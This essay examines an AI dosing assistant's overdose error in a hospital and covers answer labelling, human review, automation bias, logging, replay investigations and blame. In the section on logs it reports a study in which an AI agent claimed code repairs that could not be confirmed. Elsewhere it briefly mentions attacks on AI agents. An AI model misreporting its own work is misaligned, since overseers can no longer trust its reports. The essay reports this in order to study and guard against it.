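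In about a quarter of its cases, one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the altered value, gave the value it had learned in training, and flagged that the source looked wrong. This response would be more useful to a pharmacist because it separates what the source contains from what the model learned in training.

Automatic checkers can miss an inference drawn from a true figure. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), most of an AI checker's misjudgments came from one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories. The claim was based on a correct statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb.

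The hospital's software should therefore assign the labels wherever it can. It can mark text as "stated" only if it copied the text from the tool output, as "calculated" only if its own code did the arithmetic, and as "not found" only if a search ran and came back empty. Everything else the model writes would count as "inferred". Software can't notice a missing assumption, so the chief pharmacist can write down the usual one for each drug, and the software can add it to every answer.

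### Whether labels change what readers believe

The closest tests used labels for uncertainty rather than inference. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw no uncertainty scores, while others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

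The scores for each step are the most like the five labels. Participants who saw them opened a link for an estimated 32% of their answers, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web less. They were less confident in their answers but no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge reliability instead of looking at outside sources. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI 73% of the time, up from 67%.

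Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested labels closer to "stated" and "not found". Their interface showed 26 researchers which claims in an AI answer the source papers supported, which they did not, and what the answer had left out. The researchers trusted the AI less than when they saw ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that labels marking text as written by AI had, in the words of its full title, "limited broader effects".

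Labels can evidently make people warier without changing what they do. A hospital that adds them shouldn't count them as a safeguard until it has tested whether they help its pharmacists catch more wrong answers. A label seems more likely to help if it is paired with a specific action, such as ordering a new test.

### The objection that every report involves interpretation

Even the score of 34 is an interpretation. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from a blood measurement and the patient's age and sex, using a formula that someone chose. Another formula might have given 32. On this view, no fact is simply "stated", and the labels imply a precision that nobody has.

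The labels record who made each interpretation. The laboratory chose the formula, has the expertise to defend it and is responsible for the result, so the pharmacist can treat the score as stated. The laboratory did not conclude "safe today" from the score of 34, so that step is an inference.

People will still disagree about borderline cases. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to judge which of two sentences expressed more certainty, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Abbas and colleagues' study, three people judged whether answers came from the passages or from memory, and they agreed with one another 75% to 81% of the time. But the important claims usually aren't borderline. For example, "the score was 34 nine days ago" is easy to tell apart from "the score is above 30 today." When reviewers can't agree, "inferred" is the safer label,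 because if it is wrong, the only consequence is an unnecessary second check.

### The objection that nobody reads so many labels

Always choosing the safer label would fill an answer with warnings. Participants in the *PaperTrail* study found that the extra detail cluttered the interface. *U-Lens* (2026) argues that readers of a long answer with many uncertainty cues still have to work out which ones matter and what to do about them.

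Directive 203 again has a sensible answer. Analysts should put the main message first and spell out the assumptions that the argument depends on. They should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so hedging everything breaks the rules too. Suppose the kidney score of 34 were one day old, within the hospital's limit of 1.5 days. The assistant could write:

> The full dose fits the hospital's rule if the kidney score is still 30 or higher. The latest score is 34, from blood taken yesterday. I found no result from today, so I'm assuming the score hasn't fallen since.

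This answer separates what the record contains from what the assistant assumed, without using tags. It flags only the assumption that would change the dose if it were false. The full set of labels can go into the log for people who have more time than a pharmacist to read them.

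## Organising human review that can catch errors

Even when an AI tool's answer is carefully worded, a pharmacist has to notice when it is wrong. Under the hospital's duty table, the pharmacist must confirm every score and its date, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Whether this oversight prevents wrong doses depends on how the hospital organises it.

### What a reviewer needs

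A reviewer needs time, competence, access to the sources, and the authority to refuse without being penalised. For instance, a pharmacist who cannot see the laboratory record can only judge whether "the full dose is fine" sounds plausible.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that people who oversee a diagnostic system may gradually become less able to check it, so hospitals have to deliberately maintain these reviewers' expertise. For example, a pharmacy could have everyone work out some doses each week without AI help.

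Refusing a dose also has to be easy. Approval takes one click, but refusal may mean a call to the ward, a late dose and a conversation with a manager about the queue. Extra effort alone makes people less likely to make corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who reviewed labels suggested by an AI system changed fewer of them when they also had to supply the right value. The pharmacist should therefore be able to refuse with one click and leave someone else to find the right dose.

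Managers should expect most refusals to turn out unnecessary. The hospital decided earlier that a new blood test is worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of preventing an overdose, so the policy can be right even if 19 out of 20 refusals are needless. A manager who questions a pharmacist about each needless refusal discourages refusals that the policy calls for.

### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

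The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias in aviation and monitoring leads people to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems that the system doesn't flag. The pharmacist made both mistakes, by approving the dose and by not noticing that the answer left out the age of the score. The report attributes the bias partly to mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the machine's judgement is better than one's own.

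Giving reviewers more time may not fix automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure makes the bias worse. It also describes a precise way to measure the bias, by counting the cases where someone reaches the right answer alone and then abandons it after seeing a wrong suggestion.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for what often follows such mistakes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protects the system and its makers. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

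The bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues were in a similar position, because they had to explain loan refusals that a system had decided. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The asymmetry is harder to spot in the hospital, where the pharmacist formally makes the decision. But if the pharmacist has no time to open the record, the formal power to refuse has little effect, and the review mainly provides someone to blame.

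Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight assigned to them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

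### Whether people catch AI errors

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

Recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI help and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published that year also found that AI help improves diagnosis on average, though the size of the effect varies and publication bias remains a serious risk.

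To test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers have to include some on purpose, because a rise in average accuracy doesn't show that people catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with sound suggestions, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed suggestions, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

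*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested which features of an answer make people accept it. In the study, 308 members of the public each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. They did not know how often it was wrong.

| What the AI gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
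| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not its answer was right. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people who had sources never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they still got most of these questions wrong.

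People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This is a reason to leave conflicting evidence in an answer. If the laboratory record and a discharge summary disagree about a kidney score, an assistant that hides the disagreement removes one of the few cues that make people suspicious.

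Pharmacists did much better in a trial by Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference photographs of the right drug. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. With correct AI advice they rejected 91.8%, or 96.1% if the AI also showed how certain it was. When the AI wrongly advised approval, they rejected 76.7%, or 83.3% if they saw its uncertainty. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice, but the 76.7% and 83.3% figures each come from only 30 decisions and differ by two bottles.

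False alarms did some harm too. When the AI wrongly advised pharmacists to reject a correct bottle, they accepted the bottle 81.2% or 86.2% of the time, against 94.6% without AI. But they mostly resisted bad advice, probably because both photographs were on the screen for them to check. The pharmacist in the overdose case saw only one sentence, without any evidence to check it against.

### Warnings and good intentions

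The easiest safeguard is a notice that AI can make mistakes, but it does little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Somebody can be sceptical without checking, or check without finding the error. In the studies the paper reviews, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. One such warning made no difference to how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them. A notice such as "This assistant sometimes treats old scores as current" is therefore probably better than "AI can make mistakes".

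The hospital also can't find out whether people check by asking them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults, many of whom said they checked AI output. But the people Ouyang and Narechania observed mostly ignored the references.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital could hide the assistant's advice until the pharmacist has chosen a dose. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

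According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these measures reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

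Evidence from professionals conflicts on whether reviewers should decide before seeing the AI's output. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately if they decided first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better if they saw the AI's findings first. The radiologists who had already decided rarely changed their minds. In Kim and colleagues' own study, an AI system showed its advice only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. When it wrongly rejected a correct bottle, pharmacists' trust fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when they had seen the same bad advice before deciding. The study did not measure how many errors the pharmacists caught.

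In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 clinicians and found no significant overall difference between those who saw the AI's diagnosis first, who scored 85%, and those who saw it second, who scored 82%. The score with conventional resources was 75%. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first did little harm because the AI alone averaged 87%, but the result might have been different if the AI had made more errors.

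Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's diagnoses moved closer to the clinician's when clinicians entered theirs first. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI system that receives the pharmacist's decision before answering is a poor check on it. If the hospital has pharmacists decide first, its software should withhold their choice from the model until the model has answered.

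This design would take little effort for a kidney score. The screen could show the score, its date and the dose rule, and the pharmacist could pick a dose before seeing the assistant's advice. The pharmacist would then look at the evidence regardless of what the assistant concluded.

### Showing the passage beside the claim

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how to present evidence to reviewers. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The last group saw an explanation by an AI model, which they were told would check the answer but which had been instructed to justify it.

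The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| Evidence shown | Time per judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

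Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, at 81% to 86%, but the main result was that people with the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer. They therefore judged the correct answers accurately but missed most of the incorrect ones. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would miss this problem, particularly if most of its assistant's answers were correct.

The paragraphs saved time without making people less watchful, but people with the whole article did somewhat better on answers that summarised several points. That difference was not statistically significant, though three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check such an answer. Irons and colleagues also left out participants who didn't open the evidence, so their figures cover only people who looked at it. Placing the evidence within the answer may persuade more people to look. *When Should I Trust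 This?* cites research in which people engaged more with sources presented this way, for example under dropdown buttons.

In the hospital, software should show the passage from the record, "34, sample taken nine days ago", next to the advice. The model shouldn't choose which passage to show, because if it has misread the record, it could pick a line that supports its mistake.

### Planting errors

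Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, found that people become more reluctant to report targets when they are rare, although their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't consistently change. If 95% of the assistant's answers are right, a pharmacist may similarly need stronger evidence before objecting to one.

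Airports use software that inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 extra displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, helped the students find more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. When students searched for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in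 the extra displays.

Reading an answer is a different task from finding a letter, so the benefit may not be the same size, but its specificity is still a useful warning. A hospital that plants only invented citations may train its pharmacists to find them while old scores go unnoticed. It should plant the errors it fears most, including old scores, missing dates and results from the wrong patient.

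Planted errors also measure how well the review works. If pharmacists catch 18 of 60 in a month, the hospital knows that they catch about 30% of that kind of error. Software must stop any planted answer that a pharmacist approves from reaching a patient, and staff should know that the hospital plants errors. Disciplining individuals over the results would encourage pharmacists to refuse everything that looks odd.

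### Second readers

If one reviewer catches 30% of errors, two who work independently should catch 51%, since the chance that both miss an error is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But people who read the same answer tend to miss the same things, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether having two people search reduces misses of rare targets. A second reviewer also doubles the cost. Arslan's experiment with AI auditors suggested that the second reader should start from the record, not from the first reader's conclusion.

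AI can act as a second reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading AI models and two commercial review tools check them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because some caught errors that others missed. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take up much of a reviewer's time if several systems each raised their own.

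All seven errors that every system missed were omissions of information Litvak had deleted from a paper. The overdose answer had the same kind of fault, since it left out the date and only its conclusion was false. A hospital shouldn't rely on an AI reader to notice omissions. Software with a list of required items, such as the score, its date and the rule, can detect a missing one every time.

### Reviewing only the risky answers

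Academic reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) sensibly proposed leaving minor citations to AI and personally checking those critical to a paper's argument. A hospital would need to find out how many more errors it would catch by choosing which answers to review.

Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers a day, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers have 300 minutes in total. A full check, which means opening every source, takes six minutes, so reviewers can either fully check 50 answers or glance at all 200 for 90 seconds each.

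| Method | Answers reviewed | Calculation | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks, chosen at random | 50 | 10 × 50/200 | 2.5 |
| Full checks, riskiest answers first | 50 | 8 of the 10 errors are among them | 8 |
| A glance at everything | 200 | 10 × 30% | 3 |

The calculation assumes that a full check finds every error, a glance finds 30% of errors, and sorting by risk puts 8 of the 10 errors among the 50 answers checked. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, false alarms take no time, and reviewers are as alert in the fifth hour as in the first.

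The assumption about full checks is too generous, because people with the whole article in Irons and colleagues' study caught only about 74% of wrong answers. At that rate, full checks would catch 5.9 errors a day with sorting and fewer than two if the answers were picked at random. Sorting would still catch more errors than glancing if it put at least five of the ten errors among the 50 answers. If it did no better than chance, glancing would be the better use of the five hours.

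Ordinary software can do much of the sorting. It can move an answer up the list if the score is close to the limit, the sample is old, two sources disagree or the drug is dangerous in overdose. An answer based on a nine-day-old score of 34, for a drug with a limit of 30, would come near the top.

AI models might also help to sort answers for review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models' ratings. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw both cues together, so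 the trial can't show which one helped. The lights also only directed attention, whereas sorting would leave the low-risk answers unreviewed.

Under the assumptions above, those 150 answers contain two errors a day, and the hospital is responsible for leaving them unchecked. It also needs to know if that number rises. Reviewers could spend 40 of their 50 checks on the riskiest answers and 10 on a random sample of the rest. If the eight errors are spread evenly among the 50 riskiest answers, this catches about 6.6 errors a day instead of 8, but the sample would find four or five errors over 20 working days, which the hospital could use to estimate how many the sorting misses. That seems worthwhile while the sorting is new, and the hospital could shrink the sample once the sorting has proved reliable.

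### Signs that review has become a formality

The simplest sign that a reviewer did not check the source is an approval that was too quick. If it takes half a minute to open the laboratory record and read the date, a pharmacist who approves an answer in ten seconds has not done so. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. The hospital should set the minimum time by timing a careful colleague on its own screens, because a proper check can be much faster when the source passage appears beside the claim. A long approval time is only weak evidence of a proper check, since pharmacists can leave an answer open while they do something else.

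Several other signs are visible in the log or in conversation with staff:

- Reviewers almost never refuse. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly chosen answers are all correct is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Someone who has approved 100 in a row has almost certainly approved a wrong one.
- Planted errors get through at about the same rate whether or not a person reviews the answers.
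- Approvals speed up when the queue gets longer, or take equally long for a routine answer and a dangerous one.
- Managers regularly overturn refusals without opening the source.
- Reviewers can't describe an answer that they would refuse.

The pharmacy manager already compares approvals per hour with the time a proper check takes, and so is well placed to watch for these signs, but may also be under pressure to keep the queue moving. The medical director, who can switch the assistant off, should therefore see the figures too.

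If the hospital can't give reviewers more time, it can give them less to review. For example, the assistant could show only the score, its date and the dose rule, instead of recommending a dose. Choosing the dose would take the pharmacist longer than approving a recommendation, but the approval would again mean that a pharmacist had looked at the evidence.

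## Investigating a wrong decision and dividing responsibility

Even a well-organised review will miss some wrong answers, and the hospital then has to find out what went wrong. Whether it can do so depends on what its software recorded at the time.

### What the hospital must have recorded

| Record | What it settles after the overdose |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist's question, word for word | Whether the pharmacist asked about today's dose |
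| Each tool call with its arguments | Whether the assistant requested the right patient and test |
| The raw output of each call | Whether the tool returned the sample date with the score of 34 |
| The dates of the sample, its release, the stored copy and the retrieval | How old the score was, and whether a newer one existed |
| The versions of the model, the instructions and the tool's code | What to run again, even if someone has since changed them |
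| The answer exactly as it appeared on the screen | Whether the pharmacist could have seen the date |
| What the pharmacist opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked at the laboratory record |
| The approval, with a name and a time | Who approved the dose, and how quickly |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected records of 220 failed runs by AI agents. With the complete record, an AI investigator identified the faulty step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs.

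A log can reveal that a workflow failed without showing where the error began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) planted a wrong reference early in an automated workflow, so that later steps worked correctly but on the wrong record. With the full log, five AI models found the step where the error had entered in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. With a log that omitted the tools' results, they still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They usually blamed the step where the damage became visible.

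Replacing the log's contents with "[REDACTED]" was just as bad for finding the origin. Hospitals have good reasons to strip patients' details from logs, but it seems better to keep the full log under the same protection as the medical record, and for as long. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short if a patient complains a year later.

### Logs written by the system under investigation

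Investigators also have to decide which parts of the log to believe. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked an AI agent's claims about its own repairs. The agent coordinates 18 others on a platform called AITRAP and announces when it has fixed the platform's code. In October 2026 the researchers took all ten announcements that described a specific change to a specific file and looked for each change in the file.

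Lei and Lei could not confirm four of the ten repairs the agent claimed. In two of these cases, matching code was in a different file from the one the agent had named, and in another it was in a different directory. In the fourth, they could no longer reproduce their own negative result. The 40% is therefore the share of claims that failed the check, not the share of repairs that never happened. With only ten claims from one system, the margin of error is wide, roughly 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei also operated both the platform and the agent.

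An investigator should not treat a system's description of its own work as a record of that work. The sentence "I checked the date" in the hospital's log proves only that the model wrote it. The log should separate text the model wrote from entries that ordinary software made while running a query, such as signed tool receipts. Neither the assistant nor the builder of the records tool should be able to edit either kind. The person leading the investigation should not be listed in the duty table, which rules out the medical director, who approved the assistant.

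### Replaying the case

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show what caused the overdose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In one set of tests of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but so did 84.6% of all the attacks tested. The high share among successful attacks therefore doesn't show that these responses are especially dangerous. Likewise, most overdoses at the hospital may involve the records tool only because most questions do.

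The alternative is to run the case again with one step corrected:

1. Restore the patient's record, the stored copy, the software versions and the conversation as they were.
2. Run the case unchanged several times and count how often the wrong answer comes back.
3. Correct one step, keep everything before it the same, and let the rest run.
4. Repeat this as many times as the unchanged case and compare the results.
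5. Undo the correction and try another step.

Suppose the hospital runs each version 20 times and gets these invented results.

| What the hospital changed | Runs in which the assistant approved the full dose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| The tool returned an error because the score was too old | 0 of 20 |
| The instructions required the age of every score | 2 of 20 |
| The stored copy was refreshed that morning | 18 of 20 |

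Refreshing the copy makes no difference because the laboratory had no newer score. Either of the other two corrections alone prevents nearly all the wrong answers, so the outcome depended on both steps.

The unchanged runs matter because an AI system may succeed on a second attempt by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs by AI agents in a simulated retailer's back office. When the agent's own action was repeated from a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without that comparison, an investigator would credit the correction with some of these recoveries. A plausible correction can also make things worse. In one case, the agent had left something out of an email to a customer. Nine of 13 AI models corrected the email, and for each of them the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount instead, and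 the agent failed all five reruns, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

The same method can test the effect of a source. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one retrieved document from the results of one search and replays everything after that search to see what the agent does differently.

Restoring the original conditions is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies started from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and adding it made every copy match the original. The hospital should therefore compare a replay with the original log, because two copies can agree with each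 other and both differ from the original. If a supplier runs the model, an exact replay may be impossible, in which case the hospital has to rely on many runs.

The hospital cannot rerun the pharmacist's decision, but it can show the same screen to other pharmacists, add the sample's age for half of them, and compare how many in each group approve the dose. These pharmacists should not know about the case, because anyone who knows that a patient was harmed will check more carefully than the original pharmacist did.

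### How well software finds the faulty step

Replaying every step takes time, so it would help if an AI model could read the log and name the faulty step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this on Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs by AI agents. The best models named the exact step in 52% of the short logs, which averaged 9 steps, and 39% of the longer ones, which averaged 29. These are large improvements on the 25.5% and 8.8% that the collection's creators reported in 2025. Naming the agent responsible was easier, and the best models did so in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the longer ones. The percentages for the longer logs appear to come from only 28 cases, so they are rough.

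Finding the step that caused a failure is harder on long tasks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps. The paper's own method found the exact step in 24.1% of them, and the best existing method found it in 13.2%. On a sample of 200 runs, stronger models raised the best result only to 31.5%. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

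Some of the reported accuracy may not come from reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step as the cause of the failure is right 67% to 96% of the time on the test sets examined. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found that predictors using simple cues, without comparing steps, could match or beat GPT-4.1, an older model.

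Canale and Soulis tested whether a model's correction made a failed run succeed, which avoided the need for human labels. The best of their 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with replaying the runs unchanged, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model's correction worked. AI models are therefore useful for choosing which step to replay first, but their answers are too unreliable to decide who was at fault.

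AI models can also be too willing to attribute a failure to a single origin. Zhu and Pu gave models logs that fitted two different origins equally well and told them to report when the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, and GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time, and never when told to rule out the alternatives first.

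A failure may not have a single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures, because in most of the others the agent had left something undone. When any of several corrections would have prevented the failure, researchers choose which step to blame by convention. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, blame the earliest. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker whose job was to catch the error. In the hospital, the first convention would place the fault with the records tool and the second with the pharmacist. A hospital that buys software to trace failures should find out which convention the software follows.

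### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to score every contributor instead of choosing one. An actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. Anyone who was not a cause at all scores 0.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

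In the hospital, the overdose happened because neither the tool nor the assistant warned about the date, and the pharmacist did not check. A warning from either one, or a check by the pharmacist, would have prevented it, assuming that a warning would have led to a new blood test. The outcome depends on each of the three failures without anything else having to change, so all three score 1.

Now suppose that the stored copy and a discharge letter both contained a wrong score, and that either would have led the assistant to approve the full dose. Correcting only the stored copy would not change the decision, because the letter would still be wrong. The decision depends on the stored copy only once somebody has corrected the letter, so k is 1 and the stored copy has a responsibility score of 1/2, as does the letter.

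| Case | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from the tool or the assistant, and no check by the pharmacist | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Two wrong sources, either of them enough | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| The same two sources, and a check by the pharmacist would have caught both errors | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means that the outcome depended on that actor. Because the outcome can depend on several actors at once, the scores are not shares of a whole, and their totals differ.

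The case with two wrong sources also shows a weakness in replaying one step at a time. Correcting either source alone would still leave the overdose, so neither would appear to have caused it. If no single correction changes the outcome, the investigator has to try correcting points in pairs. The eight points on the hospital's map form 28 pairs.

If the log shows that the assistant answered from the stored copy and never opened the letter, the letter was not a cause and scores 0. The stored copy still scores 1/2 if the assistant would otherwise have used the letter.

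People seem to reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which this measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assign responsibility within a group. But it would be a poor way to divide compensation, because a builder's score would fall from 1 to 1/2 if somebody else's data was also wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that American courts generally don't treat one wrongdoer more leniently because there was another.

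### From cause to blame

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a child pokes the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's degree of responsibility is 1, but hardly anyone would blame him.

They therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each one seemed. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

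By the hospital's formula, a pharmacist who knew that the sample was nine days old should have put the chance that the score had fallen below 30 at 26%. The approval's degree of responsibility would be 1 if the score had fallen below 30 and 0 otherwise, so the pharmacist's degree of blame would be 0.26. A pharmacist who thought 34 was that morning's score would have put the chance near zero, and so would have almost no blame. The dispute would then be about what the pharmacist should have known. Chockler and Halpern say that a lawyer would argue that a doctor who gave a drug without checking for high blood pressure should have known of the danger, if it was well documented.

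The people who let the tool return scores of any age are to blame in a different way, because their choice affected every patient. If one lookup in 1,000 returns an old score for a patient who now needs the half dose, and nobody notices, then at 200 lookups a day the chance of at least one overdose in 30 days is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Each patient's risk was small, but the designers could be almost certain that somebody would be harmed.

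Duties also matter, because they determine what counts as a correction. The overdose would not have happened if the laboratory's record had contained 27, but 34 was the correct entry. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since this affects what people regard as a cause. A hospital can use the duty table to define what is normal.

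Suppose the table was in force, but the chief pharmacist had never set a maximum age for scores. The tool's output included the sample date.

| Party | Degree of responsibility | Duty assigned beforehand | What it could have known | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0 | Store the score with the time of the sample: done | Nothing was wrong with its record | None |
| Builder | 1, for the tool's missing warning | Return the date with every score: done | Hospitals would set doses on old scores | Some, for a design that invited the mistake |
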